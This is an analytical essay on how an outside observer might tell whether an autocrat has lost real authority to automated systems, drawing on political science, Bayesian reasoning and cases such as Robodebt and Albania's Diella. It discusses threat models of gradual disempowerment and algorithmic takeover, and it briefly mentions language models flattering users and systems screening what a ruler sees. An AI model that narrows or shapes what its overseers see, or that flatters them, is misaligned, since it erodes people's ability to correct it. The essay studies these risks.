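# How to tell whether an autocrat has become a figurehead to automated systems

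## What a figurehead to machines would be

A figurehead is a ruler who holds the formal right to decide but whose wishes no longer change what the state does. Monarchies and dictatorships have had many, usually with a minister, a general or a relative governing in their place. Now that governments hand parts of their work to artificial intelligence, several writers have argued that software could take over the minister's role while the ruler still signs the orders.

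Suppose a president rules by decree. Each morning, software puts thirty decrees on his screen, each with a summary of the problem, a recommended answer and a couple of weaker alternatives. He signs them before lunch. In the spring he asked for cheaper bread. He read in the next summaries that the grain supply was sound and his request was already being handled, but the price of bread did not change. He is still in office, his portrait hangs in every school and his signature is on every order, but the orders would have been the same if he had wanted something else.

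In this picture, the president has full formal authority but no real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision. Real authority is effective control over what the decision contains, whoever signs it. The distinction is familiar from the economics of firms, where Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole used it in the 1990s to describe bosses who approve projects they know too little about to judge.

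A ruler is a figurehead only if the decrees would stay the same when he wanted something else. A ruler who signs everything because he agrees with it is not a figurehead, since the decrees would change if his wishes did. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines an actor as in control if it can set attainable goals whose outcome is not already settled, and can then reliably achieve them. A figurehead can still set goals, but he achieves only those that would have come about anyway.

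From here on, "automated system" means software that selects information, drafts text, or makes or carries out decisions for the state. It need not be very advanced. A program that flags tax returns counts, and so does an AI agent, which works through a task of many steps on its own.

### Who decides behind the signature

When people hand decisions to software, this is usually ordinary delegation, which means the person in charge can still check the decisions, refuse them and take them back. A finance minister who lets a program choose which tax returns to audit has delegated if she reads a sample of the files, sends some back, and could return the work to clerks next year. If she rejects or changes what the program proposed, she has made an override. If delegation holds all the way up to the ruler, the right explanation of the state's actions is ruler control, which means the ruler decides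 what the state does and uses the system to do it.

Under insider rule, the officials, operators or suppliers behind the system make the decisions. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), which treats the court politics of imperial China as a model for AI in government, retells a story from the historian Sima Qian. Zhao Gao, chancellor to the Second Emperor of Qin, was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would go along with it, so he brought a deer to court and called it a horse. When the emperor asked the men around him, some kept silent, some agreed with the chancellor and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted. The emperor kept his title, but the officials had learned that telling him the truth was dangerous. An insider today could get a similar result by editing a system's settings, and everyone else would take the output for the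 machine's own.

The stranger possibility is system rule, in which the system's outputs determine policy and no person can reliably change them. The system need not intend to rule, or intend anything. Chin and colleagues make the related argument that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

No state is known to be under system rule, so an example has to come from automated administration at a lower level. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for fraud risk, with dual nationality as one of the variables. Claimants with high scores faced strict enforcement and debt collection. Case officers kept the right to review each file, but according to Niu, they could not in practice overcome the presumption of guilt that came with the score. The comparison is only partial, because the scores constrained claimants and case officers but did not prevent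 a parliamentary inquiry from examining the affair and condemning it in 2020. A system would rule a whole state only if even those at the top were unable to overrule it and no inquiry could reach it.

### How control could move without a coup

Niu's "Chancellor Trap" describes how a sovereign can lose power without anyone seizing it. The sovereign keeps the right to decide, which Niu calls *auctoritas*, but governing power, or *potestas*, shifts to whatever layer routes the information, prepares the drafts and supplies the measures of success. This happens mostly because approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record underneath it, and a busy ruler who takes the easier course every day is behaving sensibly. Niu calls the resulting shortfall in checking a verification gap. The process has four steps, each of which can look like good administration.

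The first is selection, in which the system chooses what the ruler sees. After the eighth-century An Lushan Rebellion, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could move them, so they used palace eunuchs as couriers. The couriers, who became the Commissioners for Privy Affairs, gradually came to decide which memorials the emperor saw first. Niu gives the example of a famine report that reaches the emperor after he has approved a campaign. The famine plays no part in his decision, even though nobody falsified the report.

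The present-day counterpart is a system that answers questions by searching a store of documents. It turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, computes how close each document is to the question, and passes on the closest few. A dissenting report can be left out just because its wording is far from that of the question, and the ruler gets no list of what was left out.

Next the system drafts the options. Each draft has the right format and precedents, and the ruler can accept it with one gesture. To refuse it, the ruler has to redo the reasoning and write an alternative, so the draft tends to become the decision. This often happened in Ming China, when secretaries attached proposed replies to the emperor's papers.

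Once the ruler has signed an order, the system carries it out. Human officials can slow an order down, soften it or refuse it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) counts this discretion, especially that of soldiers and police, among the main things that have kept states tied to human needs. A ruler usually finds it a nuisance, but the same officials are the people he would call to stop an order he had already signed. If software carries out his orders, he also has to go through the software to stop them.

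Finally, the system reports on the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review, and that any review may depend on more AI. Niu adds the familiar problem that a measure stops being a good one once a system optimises for it. In the bread example, the price index can improve while the queue at the bakery gets longer.

Chin and colleagues describe any working control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The four steps form such a loop, because the first step selects from the reports that the last step produced the day before. If software handles only one step, the ruler still has a remedy. For example, if it only filters his papers, he may still hear about the harvest from a provincial governor. He has no remedy left when all four steps are handled by the same system, or by systems that draw on the same data.

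Niu compares Zhao Gao's frightened officials to language models, which tend to agree with whatever view the user has stated, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. The comparison is fair when it comes to bad information, but it fits a figurehead less well. A figurehead's wishes have no effect on what the state does. When software flatters a ruler, the result is misinformed ruler control, because the state still acts on his wishes, perhaps more than it should.

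### Why an autocrat may be more exposed

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from before the 2024 US election, the historian Yuval Noah Harari bases his argument about dictators on the idea that a dictatorship is a centralised information network. All information is supposed to flow to one place, and all orders come from it. A dictatorship has few of the mechanisms, such as courts, a free press and elections, that let democracies correct mistakes made at the centre, so those mistakes tend to persist.

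His second argument is that AI could become the autocrat's rival. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors, wives and cousins overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens of them. An autocrat who adopts AI gains a subordinate more powerful than himself, with no known way to control it. Where one person holds all the power, a subordinate needs to manipulate only that person, since "whoever controls that person controls the empire." Harari thinks autocrats are easy to manipulate because they are paranoid.

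Elsewhere Harari has called this outcome an "algorithmic takeover". He thinks it is far more likely than a robot rebellion, and far easier in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy. One thing still missing, he says, is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up.

These two claims are in tension. A paranoid ruler may be easy to frighten, but he is also slow to trust, and Harari says the takeover still needs his trust. Such a ruler might well run two systems against each other, as autocrats have done with their security services. The Roman evidence is also about people with armies and ambitions. Software can occupy the same position close to the ruler, between him and everyone else, but it may share none of their motives. Harari offers no evidence that an AI system has ever persuaded an autocrat to do anything.

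Fear among subordinates seems a stronger reason to worry. An official who notices that the system is wrong has to tell a ruler who may have bought it, praised it and signed its decisions. The system's error is also much harder to prove than the point made by the Qin officials who called a deer a deer.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at incentives. They argue that AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated grab for power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. States have served people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. If machines do this work, the state needs people less and can more easily ignore them, much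 like governments that live on oil revenue.

They give three reasons why rulers would nonetheless go ahead: competition with other states, cheaper and faster administration, and tighter control. On control, they note that AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build their own power bases, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. To an autocrat this must look like the answer to the Roman problem, since AI can replace the general who might plot against him. Harari would say that the autocrat has only exchanged one dangerous subordinate for a worse one. The disagreement is entirely about whether the autocrat can control the AI systems.

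Kulveit and colleagues describe an endpoint where humans nominally hold sovereignty but high-level decisions are disconnected from citizens "and even politicians". They are concerned mainly with the citizens' loss of control. The ruler's own loss follows fairly directly from it, because he would have relied on the same people who could have restrained him to keep the system in check. The argument is based on incentives, and they do not claim that any state has reached this endpoint.

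### What the ruler may still hold

There is good reason to doubt that any of this amounts to losing power, because someone still has to set an automated system's goals and thresholds. What counts as fraud and how many false accusations are tolerable are political choices that computing can't make on its own. Chin and colleagues make the more general point that control comes in levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A ruler who orders the deficit halved and never looks at a budget line has given up control of individual spending decisions but kept control of the result he cared about. By this standard, most supposed figureheads would still hold power and would only have delegated tasks to software.

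This seems right for systems that score and sort, but it is weaker in two other situations. First, the person who sets the thresholds may be a technician or contractor the ruler has never heard of. A human other than the ruler is then making the decision, and the ruler is a figurehead under insider rule. Second, general-purpose language models can draft a five-year plan's targets as easily as its measures. If the system has also selected the evidence for those targets, the ruler sets goals only formally, just as he issues decrees. He still controls the goals only if he could set one that the system did not recommend and see the state pursue it.

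### Titles given to AI systems

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of system rule in any state. Governments have given AI systems formal posts, but these have attracted far more attention than their legal content justifies.

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, comes closest to the setting Harari has in mind. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that from January 2026 a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. He listed its tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time, giving technical advice and making policies more efficient, and did not mention a vote (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). As announced,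 this is the mildest kind of delegation, but an adviser that sits on every board is well placed for the first two steps, selection and drafting.

Albania made a bolder claim in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot named Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Reuters (2025) reported that it would manage and award all public tenders. Albania is an electoral democracy and a candidate for the European Union, so the case provides evidence about titles but little about autocrats. The decree behind the announcement was also more modest than the publicity. Kayser-Bril pointed out within weeks, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, that it made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the system.

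A year later Diella had no ministry, staff or budget of its own, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of the public procurement agency said the tender project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion that its managers had rigged tenders for a criminal group. There is no sign that anyone used Diella for this, but if it ever does award contracts, the first thing to suspect would be that insiders were ruling through it.

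Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises them. The court held that Diella is a software platform without legal personality and that nothing in the decrees makes it a member of the Council of Ministers. It also held that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials, and that the competent official remains responsible whatever tool he uses. Two judges would have struck the provisions down (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026).

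The third case is Kazakhstan, whose sovereign wealth fund has reportedly given an AI system a voting seat on its board. A vote would be a formal right that neither the Emirati adviser nor Diella has. It would still be one of several votes, and the board runs a fund rather than a state.

None of these titles is evidence of real authority. The Albanian ruling settles who is accountable for a tender, which is a question of formal authority. An official could be accountable for every tender and still sign whatever ranking the software produced. A system could also hold real authority without a title, just as the Tang commissioners gained theirs after starting as messengers.

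### Reading power from outside

Outsiders have long had to work out who holds power under human rulers. During the Cold War, Western analysts could not sit in on the Politburo, so they studied who stood near the leader on Lenin's tomb during parades, the order in which *Pravda* printed names, and whose portrait had been taken down. This practice became known as Kremlinology, which means inferring who holds power in a secretive regime from indirect public evidence. It was designed to distinguish between people, and software does not appear in public as officials do. Some of its methods may still transfer, particularly those that compared what a leader was known to want with what the state then did.

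The strength of any such sign as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is under one explanation than under another. A sign that is very common among figureheads can still be very weak evidence if it is also common among rulers in control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler signs everything put before him in 80 per cent of states under system rule and in 60 per cent of states under ruler control. The ratio is 80 to 60, or about 1.3. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 100 for system rule should move only to about 1 to 75 on seeing such a ruler.

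Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that, with the growth of the AI sector held constant, fewer AI failures became publicly visible where the state was more capable and more digitised. Niu offers this result, the only statistical one in the study, as a check on plausibility, and reads it as consistent with administrations that absorb their failures before anyone outside hears of them. It is equally consistent with administrations that fail less often.

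## Why obedience and capture look alike from outside

Niu's result can be read in two ways because a well-run administration and a secretive one can both leave little on the record. A ruler who raises no objections is just as hard to interpret. Suppose two presidents each sign thirty machine-drafted decrees a day and never send one back. One finds nothing to correct because his system has learned his wishes so well. The other has given up trying to change decrees that his system would issue whatever he wanted. A diplomat who reads the official gazettes sees thirty signatures a day in both countries.

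Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations. The presidents differ only in what would happen if they objected, and neither objects. A year of signatures will therefore not help the diplomat distinguish them any more than a morning of signatures would. He needs to observe an event that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other.

### Control without commands

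A ruler in full control may have good reason to say nothing. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions, under which people adjust their conduct to the reaction they expect from someone powerful, who then has no need to react. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who said in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, over Venezuela. Crowe thought this showed how little influence the public had. Friedrich concluded the opposite, because officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would take a proposal and avoided whatever would have caused an outcry.

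An automated system could do this more thoroughly than Crowe's colleagues. Its developers can train a model on the ruler's past decisions, have it estimate how likely he is to sign each draft, and show him only the drafts that score well. If the model is accurate, he refuses almost nothing, because the system has already discarded what he would have refused. An observer who calculated his refusal rate would mostly be measuring how well the model predicts his decisions.

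The adjustment can also go the other way. A ruler who has asked for cheaper bread three times without result may give up and request only what he expects to get. Chin and colleagues count giving up after a failed goal among the ways an actor can lose the ability to change its goals. Giving up improves the ruler's record, since everything he now asks for happens.

Friedrich suggested looking for reversals. If an observer can trace the reversal of a decision to a particular person or group, that person or group probably influences many other decisions in which nothing visible happened. By this rule, one decree withdrawn because the ruler objected would be stronger evidence of his power than a year of signatures. Reversals are difficult to trace, however, because officials who want the ruler to look vigorous can announce one and give him the credit, even if the system proposed it.

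### The club behind the door

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, used statistics to try to solve the same problem for American regulators. They studied the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil producers and cereal manufacturers and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people in Washington regarded it as a runaway agency. Scholars who believed that regulators governed themselves pointed out that Congress seldom held hearings on them, reviewed their budgets and appointments only superficially, and often knew little about their work.

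Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) argues that all this evidence fits congressional control equally well. Committees can reward an agency through its budget and influence appointments before anyone is nominated, while their staff monitor the agency informally. Hearings are a burdensome punishment, which Congress saves for agencies that get out of hand. The better this "club behind the door" works, the less often Congress has to use it. Weingast's *The congressional-bureaucratic system* (1984) says more bluntly that much of the earlier evidence on the question "is not evidence at all".

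AIER, an American free-market think tank, compares the unused powers of Congress to nuclear weapons, which restrain an opponent without being fired. The analogy is good, but it also shows the problem, because an unfired missile looks the same from outside whether or not it still works.

Weingast and Moran compared the FTC's work with its overseers' changing preferences to separate the two explanations. They measured those preferences with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives members of Congress for their votes. The scores alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. They then compared the scores of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with the cases the agency brought between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under the new Truth-in-Lending Act, and a smaller share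 under older laws on small-business protection and the labelling of fur and wool. The agency's work followed its overseers' preferences even though hearings were rare.

They explain the quarrel of 1979 in the same way. After the 1976 election, four of the subcommittee's six members were new. Its average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The agency still had many cases under way that the old members had wanted, and its new chairman had been chief of staff of the old parent committee. On this account, the FTC had never escaped congressional control, and the new subcommittee was punishing it for obeying the old one. However, the estimates stop in 1976, so the agency's response to the new members is an untested prediction.

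The political scientist Terry Moe replied in 1987. Wikisum's *Moe*, an anonymous summary of his article, comes from student notes whose editor does not vouch for them, but the objections it lists are clear enough to judge on their merits. Moe objected that these studies assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. He also disputed their statistics and argued that an agency has several masters. President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who cleared out the FTC's patronage staff and turned it into an activist agency, while Congress largely went along. The subcommittee's scores and the agency's cases could therefore have moved together without one causing the other.

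The objection about several masters is even more serious for an autocracy. Suppose a ruler's speeches turn towards irrigation and the decrees soon follow. The ruler may be directing the system, but an adviser may have written the speeches and adjusted the system, or the system may have drafted both the speeches and the decrees. Weingast and Moran could measure what senators wanted from their voting records, which the FTC did not produce. An autocrat has no voting record, so an observer needs other evidence of his wishes that the system could not have influenced, such as an unscripted remark or an enthusiasm he had before the system arrived.

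Moe also pointed out that Congress can punish an agency by cutting its budget, but if the agency's fault is doing too little, the cut makes matters worse. A ruler whose only real threat is to switch the system off has the same problem. He can't use that threat to make a system give bread higher priority if switching it off would also disrupt the grain supply.

### Cases where wishes conflict

In a 1957 paper, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a more demanding standard. He defined power as the extent to which one person can get another to do something they would not otherwise do, and expressed it as a difference between two probabilities. If *p₁* is the probability that the state does something when the ruler tries to bring it about, and *p₂* is the probability that it does the same thing when he does not try, then the ruler's power over that action is *p₁* − *p₂*.

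Suppose a ruler asks for a bread subsidy and has a 90 per cent chance (*p₁*) of getting it. If the chance without his request (*p₂*) would have been 10 per cent, his power over the subsidy is 0.8, the difference between the two. If it would have been 90 per cent anyway, his power is zero. His requests succeed at the same rate in both cases. An outsider can estimate *p₁* by counting the requests that succeed, but cannot estimate *p₂* this way, because it depends on what would have happened if the ruler had not asked.

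Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, discussed the popular belief that "they" run things, whether "they" are the old families, the bankers or a party boss behind the scenes. He warned that such a belief can take a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, the believer can suppose that a hidden group does, and if that group doesn't rule either, that there is another behind it.

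The claim that the system rules can go wrong in the same way. If the ruler rejects a decree, a determined believer will say that the system allowed for the rejection. If he dismisses the engineers, the believer may say that the system led him to replace them. The claim then predicts nothing, and nobody has a reason to accept it.

Dahl therefore set three conditions for testing whether a group rules. The group must be well defined. There must be a fair sample of important decisions in which its preferences conflict with those of any other group that might plausibly be in charge. And in those cases the group's preferences must regularly prevail. He complained that C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, sociologists known for their books on American elites, had not seriously examined specific cases. Domhoff, a sociologist who quotes the complaint, thinks it turned a dispute about who held power into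 one about method.

To apply the test to system rule, an observer names the system, finds decisions in which its recommendation conflicted with a known wish of the ruler, and counts how often the outcome matched each. The president in the bread example wanted cheaper bread and did not get it. One such failure means little, since rulers in full control also fail, often because there is no grain. If the state had the grain and the money but did the opposite of what he wanted on bread, then housing, then conscription, the case for system rule would become serious.

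The test can count only open conflicts, which is a major limitation. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in the 1960s that power also lies in keeping awkward questions off the agenda. Niu applies their point to AI and describes a sovereign who is free to choose, but only among options that someone else has set. A system that selects the ruler's evidence may also shape what he wants, and then there will be no conflict to observe. So finding no conflicts does not show that the system hasn't captured the ruler.

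Dahl also warned about the "chameleon", a senator who guesses which side will win and then joins it, and so appears to win every vote. A figurehead can appear to be in control in the same way, by predicting what the system will do and demanding it first. An observer can guard against this by counting only wishes that the ruler expressed well before anyone could have predicted the outcome.

In the story of Zhao Gao and the deer, the chancellor called a deer a horse in front of the emperor to learn which of them had power. Nobody could honestly think a deer was a horse, so siding with the chancellor could not be an honest opinion, as it might have been on an ordinary matter. In the passage Niu translates from Sima Qian, the emperor laughs and asks whether the chancellor is mistaken, so the officials knew his view when they answered. Those who said "horse" contradicted the emperor to his face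 to please the chancellor. Niu describes the result as a separating equilibrium, a game theory term for a situation in which people with different loyalties act differently and so reveal their loyalties.

An outsider would have had to be in the room that day to tell the difference. A visitor after the prosecutions would have found a court as harmonious as a well-loved emperor's. Even if the story is true, it is a single case and shows only whom the officials feared. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, and the story may be a legend.

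### What a quiet record is worth

Niu's statistical study applies the same question to whole administrations in ten rich industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu uses the United Nations' Online Service Index to measure how far each state has moved its dealings with citizens online. Niu then tests whether a country's score is related to whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, contains any incident for that country the following year. The models compare each country with itself over time and allow for a general trend.

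In the main model, with 80 observations, the coefficient on the index is −1.004 (standard error 0.498), significant only at the 10 per cent level. If the index is on its usual scale from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. A second model, a conditional logit, uses only the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without, which gives 48 observations. Its coefficient is −6.337 (standard error 3.190), significant at the 5 per cent level. In this model, the same rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of almost half in the odds of a recorded incident.

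Niu also tested whether more digitised states have fewer incidents per inhabitant, and found almost no association (−0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu takes this to mean that digitised states keep some failures from becoming public, but have no fewer incidents once one has. The evidence for this is thin, because Niu describes the model as covering only cases in which an incident was recorded, yet reports the full 80 observations for it, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

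The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the annual figures contain fewer separate measurements than their number suggests. Standard errors calculated from six or ten countries are also unreliable. Niu asks readers to treat the results as suggestive.

The database records a failure only if someone reported it publicly, so even a precise result would not show whether a state had few failures or just few reported ones. Niu accepts that the data can't rule out that high-capacity states really are safer.

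To make the darker reading plausible, Niu points to the Dutch benefits affair and to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued welfare debts automatically and led to a Royal Commission. Both countries scored very well on digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time with little public attention. These cases prove that a quiet record can hide serious harm. They can't show how often it does, because we know about them only because the harm eventually became public, and quiet states with nothing to hide don't become case studies.

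We can learn even less about autocracies from the study, because it includes none. The database depends on reporters and critics who can publish what they find. Where censors can stop them, few incidents will appear, however well or badly the software works. The study also measures whether the public hears about failures, not whether the ruler can correct them.

### Weighing a sign

A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations at a time, but an observer can weigh all three together using Bayesian updating. Before seeing the sign, the observer gives each explanation a probability, called its prior. After seeing it, the observer multiplies each prior by the probability of seeing the sign if that explanation were true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

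This example uses invented priors and invented chances for each sign. The priors are 90 per cent for ruler control, 8 per cent for insider rule and 2 per cent for system rule. The first sign is that the ruler goes a year without refusing anything. The second is that he publicly demands the same change several times and the state keeps doing the opposite.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a year without refusals | Probability after that sign | Chance of repeated defiance | Probability after that sign |
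| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruler control | 90% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.02 | 50% |
| Insider rule | 8% | 0.70 | 9% | 0.10 | 22% |
| System rule | 2% | 0.95 | 3% | 0.50 | 28% |

For the first sign, the products are 0.540, 0.056 and 0.019, which sum to 0.615. The probability of system rule is therefore 0.019 divided by 0.615, or about 3 per cent. For the second sign, the products are 0.018, 0.008 and 0.010, and the probability of system rule rises to about 28 per cent. The second sign is far stronger evidence, even though a figurehead's state defies him only half the time in this example, because a ruler in control would very rarely tolerate defiance. Ruler control is still the most likely explanation.

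The result depends heavily on the prior. If the observer starts with a 0.2 per cent probability of system rule and gives the difference to ruler control, the same defiance raises the probability of system rule to only about 4 per cent.

The most tempting mistake is to count related signs as if they were independent. An observer might note that the ruler refuses nothing, signs within minutes, holds short meetings, asks for no second drafts and has cut his private office. If the observer gave each of these five signs the same chances as the first sign in the table and multiplied them together, the probability of system rule would rise from 2 to about 16 per cent. But all five might have a single cause, such as a lazy ruler who trusts his staff. In that case they should count as one sign, and the probability is close to 3 per cent.

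An analyst should estimate how likely each new piece of evidence is under each explanation, given the evidence already counted. A ruler who signs documents within minutes will refuse very few, whether the ruler or the system is in charge. Once the speed is known, the lack of refusals may have a probability of 0.95 under ruler control and 0.97 under system rule, so it barely helps to distinguish the two.

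Double counting distorts the estimate more when the sign is strong. If two newspapers report the same act of defiance and the observer counts it as two acts, the estimated probability of system rule rises from 28 to about 81 per cent. This can easily happen in a closed country, where many reports come from the same exile or intelligence briefing.

### How earlier claims of figureheads fared

Priors should be based on past cases where there are any. There is no confirmed case of rule by automated systems, so 2 per cent is a guess, and probably too high. Some human rulers have been said to be fronts for other people, but those episodes are not a proper sample.

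In June 1948 President Harry Truman told a crowd in Oregon that he liked Stalin, but that Stalin was a "prisoner of the Politburo", the Soviet Communist Party's top committee. Truman had met Stalin at Potsdam in 1945 and thought he could deal with him. When the Soviet government then broke what Truman took to be its agreements, he concluded that others were overruling Stalin. The Soviet archives, which opened after 1991, show nearly the opposite. Politburo members sought Stalin's approval and feared for their lives. In 1949 Stalin had the wife of his longest-serving colleague, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrested, and in 1950 he had Nikolai Voznesensky, a member of the Politburo, shot.

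Truman had seen something like the strong sign in the table, a state that acted against its ruler's declared wishes. He mistook what Stalin told foreigners for what Stalin wanted. An observer who allows for such lies has to assign a higher probability to a state appearing to defy a ruler who is in control. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20, seeing the sign raises the probability of system rule to only 5 per cent instead of 28.

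Kim Jong Un was still in his twenties when he succeeded his father in North Korea in December 2011. Many analysts expected his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, and a few senior generals to govern for him. They based this on his age, his short preparation, and the line of officials who walked beside his father's hearse. In July 2012 the regime removed one of these men, the army chief Ri Yong Ho, and in December 2013 it executed Jang. The idea that others ruled for Kim returned in 2014, when he was not seen in public for about six weeks and some exiles said that a party department was really in charge. He came back with a walking stick and has remained in power.

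The claim that Kim was a figurehead has held up poorly for his reign as a whole, but it may have been partly true at the start. The removal of a supposed regent shows who was stronger on the day the regent fell, but it is weak evidence of who made the decisions in the months before.

The claim about Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the president of Algeria, held up much better. After a stroke in April 2013, he rarely appeared in public and gave no speeches. He won another term in 2014 without campaigning in person. Many Algerians believed that his brother Saïd governed in his name with army officers and businessmen. In late 2015, nineteen public figures asked to see the president because they doubted that he was making the decisions himself, but they did not get a meeting. Mass protests followed his announcement in 2019 that he would run for a fifth term, and he resigned after the army chief turned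 against him.

In 2015 Algeria's presidency dismissed Mohamed Mediène, who had run military intelligence for 25 years. Some saw this as proof that Bouteflika still ruled, and others as the work of his brother and the army chief. After Bouteflika resigned, a military court convicted his brother Saïd of conspiring against the state, but he was acquitted at a retrial in 2021. It is fairly safe to say that the president was not governing in any normal sense in his last years, but much harder to say who was.

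Three famous cases can't provide a rate, because they leave out the rulers whom nobody thought to doubt, including any figureheads who went unnoticed. But the claim that held up began with direct evidence that the ruler could no longer do the job, while the two that fared badly relied on inferences from the ruler's youth or his government's conduct. An observer should therefore change the priors when a ruler is visibly incapable, before looking at any automated system. If the priors became 40 per cent for ruler control, 58 for insider rule and 2 for system rule, then with the chances in the table, the same public defiance would raise the probability of insider rule to about 76 per cent and that of system rule to only 13.

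## Decisions issued faster than people can review them

An outsider can sometimes show, without any source inside the palace, that a state issues more decisions than its officials could read. The measure is the available review time per decision:

available review time = (reviewers × working seconds per reviewer) ÷ decisions issued

Suppose an interior ministry issues 50,000 permits, fines and detention orders a day, and forty officials each spend six hours a day reviewing them. That gives them about 17 seconds per decision. If a proper review takes ten minutes, they can finish 1,440 a day, under 3 per cent of the total. To review every decision properly, the ministry would need about 1,400 officials.

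The 17 seconds is the most time the officials could spend on each decision, on average. They may approve permits without reading them and spend an hour on each detention order, or they may review nothing at all. They can also control many decisions by checking a few. If they draw their 1,440 files at random and find mistakes in 72, the minister knows that roughly 5 per cent of the day's decisions are wrong, give or take about one percentage point, and she can have the system changed. Factories control quality this way, and it counts as delegation, though it does little for people whose files were not checked.

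More time for review does not guarantee control. A president who signs thirty decrees in three hours has six minutes for each. He can read every summary in that time and still not know whether the grain supply is sound, because the system that drafted the decrees also wrote the summaries.

### What an outsider can count

The number of decisions is often the easiest input to find. Gazettes number their decrees, courts publish dockets, complaints from drivers can indicate the volume of fines, and governments at war often announce how many targets they have struck. Staffing is harder to establish, because budgets, job advertisements and old telephone directories show roughly how many people work in an office, but not how many of them review decisions or how much time they spend on it.

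These errors multiply. Suppose the observer knows only that the interior ministry has 20 to 80 reviewers, that they review for two to six hours a day, and that it issues 40,000 to 60,000 decisions a day. The time available per decision could be anywhere from 2.4 to 43 seconds, an eighteenfold range. Even at 43 seconds, the officials could give a ten-minute review to only 7 per cent of cases, so the conclusion still holds. If the central estimate had been ten minutes, errors of the same relative size would give a range from under two minutes to 25, and the observer would have learned almost nothing.

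The observer also has to decide what counts as one decision, since a single decree can pardon 3,000 prisoners. A high rate that lasts for months is better evidence than a burst, because a new president who signs a hundred orders in his first week may have had staff working on them for a year.

### Robodebt

Australia's government took people out of the review in its Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. If a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, averaging would give her an income of A$1,000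 in every fortnight. She would then appear to have earned money while claiming, a mistake that a clerk with her payslips could have seen.

The department had previously kept people in the process, but it removed the human check when it automated fully. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the department did this to try to raise as many debts in a week as it usually raised in a year. To keep up with that 52-fold increase, the same staff would have had to cut an hour-long review to about 69 seconds. By late 2016, the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

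The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts solely by averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). By then the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

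Robodebt was a scheme in a democracy, so it is weak evidence of how an autocrat might lose power. It does show that a government can lose track of individual cases while keeping control of the rule that decides them. Ministers could have ended averaging in any of those three years, and it stopped when they chose to end it. The Royal Commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal, which is a human failure rather than a lack of time to review decisions.

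### Targets in Gaza and Iran

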